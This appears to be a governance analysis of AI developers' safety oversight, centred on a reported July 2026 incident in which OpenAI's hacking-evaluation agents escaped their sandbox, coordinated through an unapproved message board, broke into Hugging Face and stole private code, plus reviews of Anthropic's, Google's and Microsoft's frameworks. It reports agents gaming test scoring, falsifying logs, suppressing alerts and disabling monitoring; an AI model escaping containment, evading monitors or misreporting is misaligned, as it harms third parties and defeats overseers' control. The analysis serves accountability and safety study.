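Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", partly by slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. That is a sensible way to judge his appointment too. He is better placed than most directors to ask what a test assumed, and unlike BP's board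 before Texas City, the committee now has at least two members with deep technical knowledge of what they oversee. But he is another part-time member, and his expertise doesn't give the committee any staff.

OpenAI had promised both states that within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's version requires at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano seems to count as the second, because he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter is entitled to be, and observers are not directors.

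California's version is less clear, because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the non-profit). If "current" means in office in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, and one of the directors serving then should have left the company's board. If it means in office at the deadline, he qualifies. The second reading seems more natural, since the purpose was to make the two boards less alike, and a newcomer does that at least as well. Even Not For Private Gain, which has strong reason to read the promise strictly, urged OpenAI to name a suitable person and did not insist on an existing director. Neither attorney general appears to have said publicly which reading is correct.

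OpenAI also promised California that it would publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. None had appeared by early September 2026. If the year runs from the restructuring, the first was due in late October, and it is unclear whether the company has published one since. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the committee has used its powers, what staff the committee has and how it heard about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. The agreement does not require OpenAI to include any of these details.

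## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had assumed that the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another, and that somebody would notice if they weren't. The isolation had failed by late May, and people at OpenAI saw evidence of this at least three times before the attack. Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

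### The test environment

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model tries to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's policy is to test for a model's full ability, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. The main remaining protection was containment, the technical isolation around the model. Each agent, a copy of one of the models, ran in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. But agents could install software through an internal server, and many sandboxes shared that server and a single login to it. OpenAI (2026) still described the environment as "highly isolated" in its first public statement on the attack, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

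The test also had faulty tasks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and at least some of them appear to be impossible. Such tasks distort scores, as they did in the coding tests that OpenAI abandoned, and here they also led agents to look for ways around them. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

### May: a message board

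On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on the software server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board that no employee had set up or approved. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw some cases of forbidden internet access.

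OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did next. Not For Private Gain writes that the team's members did not understand the significance of what they had seen. They would have had to realise that it affected more than their own experiment to escalate it. The people who most needed to know were running hacking tests on the same server, and a team that only repaired its own training run would have had no obvious reason to contact them.

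### 27 June: the test continues

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

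Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the alert among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff on call noticed this alert and correctly worked out what the agents were doing. They seem to have accepted the risk, perhaps because hacking during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working. They may not have known that agents had reached the internet in May. OpenAI has not published their reasons. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning by any employee.

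Escalation would have required a rule that took the decision away from whoever was on call. OpenAI has since begun to write one, which will define the behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. This suggests that in June nobody had clearly told staff to escalate such behaviour.

With hindsight the alert looks more alarming than it may have seemed at the time. The public does not know how many similar alerts the same people handled that month, or how many turned out to be harmless. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, staff may have become used to them, as NASA's engineers did to damaged seals. But stopping the test unnecessarily would only have delayed it, whereas continuing it by mistake could harm people outside the company.

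### 4 to 7 July: the crash and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that something had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had put a rebuilt server into use, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the main flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

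This was a quick and competent repair of a faulty server. However, OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. The staff on call had identified the board eight days earlier, on 27 June, while investigating the previous alert, but their finding had not reached those leaders.

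That makes it a blind spot in the strict sense. It is also relevant to Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model, because before the July tests began, some OpenAI staff had seen evidence that the company's agents could get around their restrictions.

OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart, or whether anyone argued for waiting. The responders had closed the route the agents had used. Anyone who also knew about the events of May and June would have recognised a third failure in six weeks, and could have asked whether the agents would find another route. The agents found one shortly after midnight GMT on 8 July. To prevent the restart, one person or group would have needed all three reports and the authority to keep the tests closed. OpenAI now plans to decide in advance who can approve restoring a system after such an incident.

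### 8 to 21 July: the attack and its discovery

The agents created a new message board on 8 July. Over the following days they found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and used them together with weaknesses in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on its live servers, took internal credentials and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible.

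Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). To suspect their own agents, OpenAI's staff would have had to connect the announcement with the break-in on their own server 12 days earlier. Another clue in OpenAI's records was that agents in unrelated research had used exposed Hugging Face logins in May.

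OpenAI discovered the connection while responding to a separate incident. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and triggered an alert. Responders began shutting down the test within six hours. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help.

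Escalation worked much better at this stage. OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face what it had found and published a statement on 21 July. Teams across the company reported regularly to its executives. By then the staff had evidence that another company had been attacked, so they did not need to interpret an ambiguous signal.

### The reports of 26 August

*Chain-of-thought monitoring*, which automatically checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, might have shown OpenAI the danger earlier. The company had used it mainly on agents that help employees write software. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI as saying that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI estimates that today's version, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

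That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it with methods it had improved once it knew exactly what to look for. An earlier warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on call on 27 June let the test continue after receiving an alert. OpenAI's new instructions for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects safety, security and research staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would probably have required them to pause the test.

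OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. When it re-examined one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, it saw that this behaviour had become more common as the run went on. The evidence was in the company's records, but nobody had looked for it in time.

The models had more safeguards in OpenAI's products than in its tests. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in those products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had good reason to test the models without these safeguards, but it supervised this more dangerous configuration less closely than the safer one.

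On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what the investigators learned during six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 records of agents at work. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

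The two reports explain the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never built such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting an answer it had obtained by cheating. Anyone who relied on the score might have mistaken cheating for hacking skill. METR faced the same problem when it calculated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

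The reports also differ on how reliable the agents' records were. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7 percent of the records they examined. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs its monitors ultimately read. Both may be true if they refer to different records. But if OpenAI is wrong, running the monitors would not have been enough to make the second assumption safe.

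Neither report provides independent evidence about the decisions OpenAI's staff made. The outside investigators focused on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, and their assignment did not cover the incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some judgements in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

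A reader who commented on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and called for the kind of access US investigators get after a plane crash. Such access would be especially useful for examining the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because OpenAI is still the only source on both. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes, and accepts that a full inquiry could take months.

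### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

In its public statements about the attack, OpenAI first mentioned the committee on 21 July, when it said it was regularly briefing members on its new controls. Three days later a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). According to the technical report, the investigation and fixes went through the company's usual safety governance, which includes the committee. OpenAI has not said when members first heard about the attack, or whether they had heard about any of the earlier failures.

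If the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board in early July, they could not have reported it to the committee. Members could have learned of it from the safety staff they meet, if one of those employees had known and thought to mention it. The leaders did know about the break-in that responders discovered on 5 July, and could have informed the committee before the tests resumed.

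It is unclear whether they had to. The committee's known interventions concern releases, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few employees used. It is also unclear whether the committee's approval right covers restarting an internal test.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on any of the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'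 Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. | Some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". |
| Discovery | By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. | An internal alert on 19 July came first, and the two companies made the connection the next day. |
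| Cause | OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. | Impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents combined in a rare way. |
| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. | Its published reply to the lawsuit does not address the number. |
| Cooperation | OpenAI withheld details and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. |

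The two sides largely agree that there were warnings and that OpenAI did not stop in time. They disagree about what the company knew and why it continued. California says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and broke its own internal policies. The technical report does not establish this, because different employees knew different facts and the people in charge may not have put them together.

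According to the complaint, the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI itself and refers to losses of control during testing, which need not have been attacks on other companies. Without a definition or a list of cases, outsiders can't tell how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face and how many were minor. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that account is accurate, it was still unsafe to assume that someone was watching, even after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring.

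The allegation about culture is the hardest to test. A restart two days after the discovery of a break-in fits a company in a hurry, but it also fits engineers who believed they had fixed the fault. Messages between the people who made the decision could help distinguish these explanations, and the lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce them.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces a fuller version of the statement, in which the company points to its technical report, the outside investigation, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These are real improvements, but most came after the attack, and California's main complaint is about what OpenAI did before it.

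### Similar failures at other developers

Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, after accidentally being left in environments without a sandbox. Their testers were relying on a sandbox being there, but the models did not have to break out of one. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

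Developers with different owners and oversight arrangements made a similar mistake about containment, so OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation. Part of the explanation is probably how the industry tests models. Developers remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability, then rely on an environment that they may have tested much less thoroughly than the model. As models get better at hacking, they may escape from environments that contained earlier models.

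This does not excuse OpenAI, because its competitors may have been careless for the same reasons, including the race to release better models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* also reports that Jake Williams, a cybersecurity specialist, considered the episode a failure of control because a fully contained model could not have done what this one did. That criticism would apply to all three companies.

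The comparison better explains why developers trusted their test environments than why OpenAI kept using one after agents had escaped from it. The way information moved inside OpenAI explains the decisions of 27 June and 7 July more convincingly, and the company's priorities may have contributed. Judging how unusual those decisions were would require knowing whether staff at Anthropic and Meta also had early warnings, and how quickly they stopped their tests.

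## Anthropic's risk reports and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic names the main safety document that its directors routinely receive. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company writes a *risk report* every three to six months about the catastrophic risks of its models and the safeguards against them. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) both receive it. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

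### From the first draft to the board

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires them to explain how each model might contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

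The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with training or release. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

Sending employees' comments to the board is a strength of the procedure. At BP, staff combined the figures for individual refineries before directors saw them, whereas Anthropic's directors should be able to read what employees thought was wrong with the report. But the directors read the comments only after the executives have made their decision. Although the board can still overrule that decision, the company may already be using the model by then.

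When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next risk report. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not require the executives to show these analyses to the board or the trust first, but the next risk report must look back at how the executives decided to use such internal models.

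In October 2024 Anthropic stopped having its board approve safety tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. The reason was practical, but the change left the board less involved in choosing tests, the step where it is easiest to lose track of assumptions.

The board and the trust must approve a risk report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests largely on *marginal risk*, the risk a developer's models add to what other developers' models already pose. A developer might argue that its model is dangerous but hardly increases the overall danger because a competitor sells a similar one. Executives who conclude that their model's risk is low in absolute terms don't need this approval, because their case doesn't depend on marginal risk.

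### An invented gap in the monitoring

Suppose a developer that follows Anthropic's procedure has thousands of AI agents working inside the company, and a monitor checks their work for sabotage. The draft risk report states that the monitor "reviews all agent activity and has found no sabotage". But one research team has moved its agents to a new tool that sends no records to the monitor, so a fifth of the agents' work goes unchecked. An engineer on the team knows this but assumes that someone will connect the tool soon.

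| Who could catch the error | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists drafting the report | Before the decision | Compare the monitor's records with the company's computing records and correct the report |
| Employees commenting on the draft | Before the decision | Point out the gap in comments that executives, directors and trustees will receive |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | At the decision | Ask for evidence, restrict the agents or delay a release |
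| Board | After the decision | Overrule the executives or, in the extreme case, replace the chief executive |
| Trust | After the decision | Request an external review, or replace directors it elected |
| Employees reading the final report | After the decision | Report the error, anonymously if they prefer |
| External reviewers, if there are any | Within about five weeks of the board receiving the report | Ask questions and publish their disagreement |

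Executives and directors have the most power but are the least likely to notice the error. They would read a confidently worded claim that nobody had contradicted, and would find the gap only if one of them asked how the company knew that the monitor covered everything. The rule on marginal risk wouldn't help, because the false claim makes the absolute risk look low, so the company wouldn't need approval from the board and the trust.

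The engineer could quickly correct the sentence if she read it. Anthropic shares the full final report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to give that larger group the full report. It narrowed the circulation because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

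According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had about 5,300 employees in September. Suppose ten people at a company of this size know about the gap, and the company picks 200 readers at random. The chance that at least one of the ten receives the full report is

1 − (1 − 200/5,300)¹⁰ ≈ 0.32

A company would choose its readers more sensibly than that, and the wider version might well include the sentence about monitoring too. But most employees can't read the most sensitive facts, so fewer people can correct mistakes in those than in the rest of the report.

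### Reports of broken rules and outside reviews

The engineer with the unmonitored tool may have a breach to report, unlike the engineer in the Portuguese example. Anthropic promises to keep its practices consistent with its risk reports, or to track and disclose noteworthy departures.

She could report the gap through an anonymous channel that Anthropic describes on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices. The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the recipients. Because that officer also approves releases and interprets the policy, Anthropic lets staff report instead to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, or to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. The company investigates each report and updates the board on all of them quarterly, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk,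 it must tell the board promptly.

Including unconfirmed reports is useful because several weak complaints about the same tool may reveal a problem that no single complaint proves. But managers still write the updates, and the policy does not guarantee that the trust will receive them.

An outside organisation also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. In the invented case, specialists drafted the report, employees commented and the executives sent everything to the board, so the company would pass. The check does not cover whether the report's claims about the monitor are true.

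External reviewers consider the substance of a risk report. They receive it with almost no redactions within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days their views on its reasoning, its redactions and any claims they dispute. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They might ask how the company measured the monitor's coverage, but under the policy they get a report and some answers to questions, and have no right to inspect the systems.

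Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, a right Anthropic gave it in April 2026 along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers. In other cases, the company is working towards external review as an experiment. Its Transparency Hub describes risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", which could suggest that reviews are compulsory more often than they are.

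### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

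Anthropic's reason was that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others kept developing AI with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it expects to take whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

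Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though the first also covers models that are about to cross it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.

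Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or a model that could help create new biological weapons but could not automate research. Anthropic plans other protections for such a model. In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

One objection is that if every developer reasons this way, none will stop first. Anthropic's argument is strongest if its competitors would continue, but the company has a commercial reason to believe they would. After reading its prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 shows that a developer can stop some work for a few weeks on its own. That doesn't refute Anthropic's argument,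 which is about a pause long enough for the company to lose its place among the leading developers.

Under the old promise, directors could ask whether the safeguards were adequate and expect the company to stop if they weren't. Now executives can answer that the safeguards are inadequate but that stopping would make the world less safe, so directors have to judge a prediction about other companies. But a rule that requires stopping tempts managers to call weak safeguards adequate. Anthropic now promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the overall risk, and that admission could give directors more honest information than a claim that the safeguards are adequate.

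### Measuring when AI speeds up AI research

The remaining promises to delay depend on one capability threshold, which is hard to measure. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. For example, if a year's progress was previously equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, doubling the rate would make it equivalent to multiplying by 81 (9 × 9), because two years' progress would happen in one.

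In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model crosses the threshold only if progress accelerates overall. For example, progress might have fallen to half its usual rate without AI's help, perhaps because new ideas had become harder to find. If AI restored it to the usual rate, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that the steady trend could well continue in such a case.

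This assumption may be wrong, because progress could suddenly speed up if the other causes of the slowdown went away. But Anthropic published the clarification and its reasons, and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define, so directors and outsiders can challenge it. JPMorgan, by contrast, told investors about its new risk model only when it disclosed its trading loss.

Anthropic's R&D automation index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The company's own models rate the work, so the index is reliable only if they judge Claude's contribution roughly as a careful person would. If they overrate or underrate it, the company will seem closer to full automation than it is, or further away. People could check the ratings by scoring a sample of the same work without seeing them. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains a related warning that once AI systems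 do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, researchers should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

### Why Anthropic created the trust

Even in a public benefit corporation, ordinarily only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust's structure in 2023, it argued that this gave directors too little incentive to protect people who had no contract with the company but might be harmed by its decisions. It therefore made the trust what it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust's special Class T stock has no claim on the company's profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this the company's main innovation.

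Anthropic meant the trust to influence rare decisions with extreme consequences and did not expect it to intervene in everyday business. For example, the trust could make sure that leaders had an incentive to test models carefully instead of putting speed to market first. Its share of the board was to grow in stages to a majority within four years, so that Anthropic could correct the design while less was at stake. The company called the arrangement an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

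Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). This makes it hard for managers to fill the trust with allies, though they can argue against candidates they dislike. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined the trust in January.

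Only one of the first five trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in late October 2026. The others were the foreign-policy specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Cuéllar had left, and one seat was empty. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The four trustees' backgrounds support this view, since none has experience of AI safety research comparable to that of Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is now a member of OpenAI's committee. They could make up for this by hiring experts or asking for external reviews.

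### What the trust can do about a risk report

The trust influences Anthropic mainly through the board, to which it has appointed at least three directors: Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, in April 2026, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, states that the trust's directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. This gives the trust a right to most of the seats, but its appointees could hold fewer if some of those seats were empty.

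The trustees also receive regular briefings on risk reports, including the tests and safeguards behind them. They can demand an external review, help decide whether a report's redactions are heavy enough to require one, and withhold approval when an argument relies on marginal risk. The company must consult them before the board changes the Responsible Scaling Policy.

But the trustees, unlike OpenAI's committee, have no general power to halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If the trustees learned of the unmonitored agents and the executives refused to act, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. The threat of removal may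 make directors listen, but replacing them would be slow, and the agents would keep working in the meantime.

Directors therefore have to do most of the checking. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's work at a drug company should help him question test results, but neither man is an AI specialist. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, chairs the board and is also the company's president, so a member of management leads the body that oversees management. She also sits on the nominations and governance committee, which Nasdaq's rules allow because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

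### Who could change the trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes in the trust's design. But it let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and it made the required supermajority larger as the trust gained power. It argued that there must be a way to change an untested structure if it goes wrong. The same provision could also let stockholders weaken the trust when it tried to use its power.

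Under the prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the same division of control in a revised prospectus, and explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

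Employees other than the founders would receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters. Thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors but less protected from the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. Dario Amodei approves the risk reports and also has one of the seven votes on the Class F share.

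One argument for this arrangement is that investors would be worse at protecting safety. Anthropic has warned that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders with a majority could try to replace leaders who delayed a profitable model. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported, each stake would be worth roughly $20 billion, so a founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion that depended on the company's success.

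Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research, but objects that it leaves safety decisions to a small group's judgement. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, which makes the company stable but also makes any one of them less likely to oppose the others over a risk report. The Class F share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust would then have the most power in board elections, but by thezvi's reading of the company's expectations, this would happen well after the most important decisions about AI.

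## Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic each created a body specifically to oversee AI safety. The boards of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX, also oversee other businesses, such as search, social networks, office software or rockets. Meta and SpaceX each have a founder who controls the shareholder vote. All four developers publish a safety framework, but the frameworks cover managers in much more detail than directors. A board committee may oversee AI even if the framework doesn't mention one, because companies also assign duties in committee charters.

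### Google's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Before the first release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning" tests to see how close it is to these levels. If the model has reached one, they add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk.

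Google therefore requires approval in advance, which OpenAI's committee may not have the right to require. But the framework's governance section doesn't specify which body gives approval or whether directors must see the test results. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

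In a report on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements the launch forums. Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes two more councils. One, led by the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the safety of artificial general intelligence. Two of the laboratory's executives chair the other, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI Principles. It also reviews safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025).

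The Futures Council is the clearest link between Google's AI managers and Alphabet's directors. Some directors can hear about AI risks there without waiting for a formal board paper. But Google separates the council from the forums that review launches, so its members may discuss long-term questions more than the tests of a particular model.

Much depends on the early warning tests, because if a model has reached neither kind of level, Google treats its risk as acceptable without further assessment. In the invented hacking test, Google could accept the risk because the model scored zero, without anyone having to check whether the practice networks resembled real ones. Google takes precautions against underestimating a model, but they help only if the tests measure the right danger. It sets alert thresholds to give early notice that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment,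 and it tries to test models with the tools and computing power that users are likely to give them.

When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it can also consider that other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's executives need approval from the board and the trust if their case rests largely on this kind of argument, while Google requires only approval from its governance function.

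### Microsoft's written assumptions

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shares its title with OpenAI's document but describes a different procedure. Staff first screen the company's most advanced models with difficult tests of general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Only models that do well enough go on to detailed tests for dangerous abilities. To keep the screening useful, Microsoft chooses tests on which the best models typically score below 70 percent. SWE-Bench Pro would no longer qualify, because the best pass rate on it is now well above that.

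Microsoft's screening assumes that a model with dangerous skills will also have strong general skills. A model adapted to a narrow field, such as virology, might be an exception. Microsoft considers general tests the best early indicator available and plans to replace them with direct tests of dangerous abilities as the direct tests improve.

For its detailed tests, Microsoft requires staff to write down the assumptions behind each evaluation, how robust the method is and any concerns about its validity. This information was missing from the invented slide with the 98 percent refusal rate. Under this rule, an engineer who knew about the Portuguese result would have an obvious place to record it.

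The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, then receive documentation of the assessment and decide whether to approve the release. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out everything the model can do. If a delegate decides, the executives may never read about the doubts.

Microsoft's framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, but the company doesn't name a board committee in it or promise that directors will see the assumptions. Executives could therefore receive a doubt in writing and not pass it on to the board. The people who run tests on users also have to follow the rules, and Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

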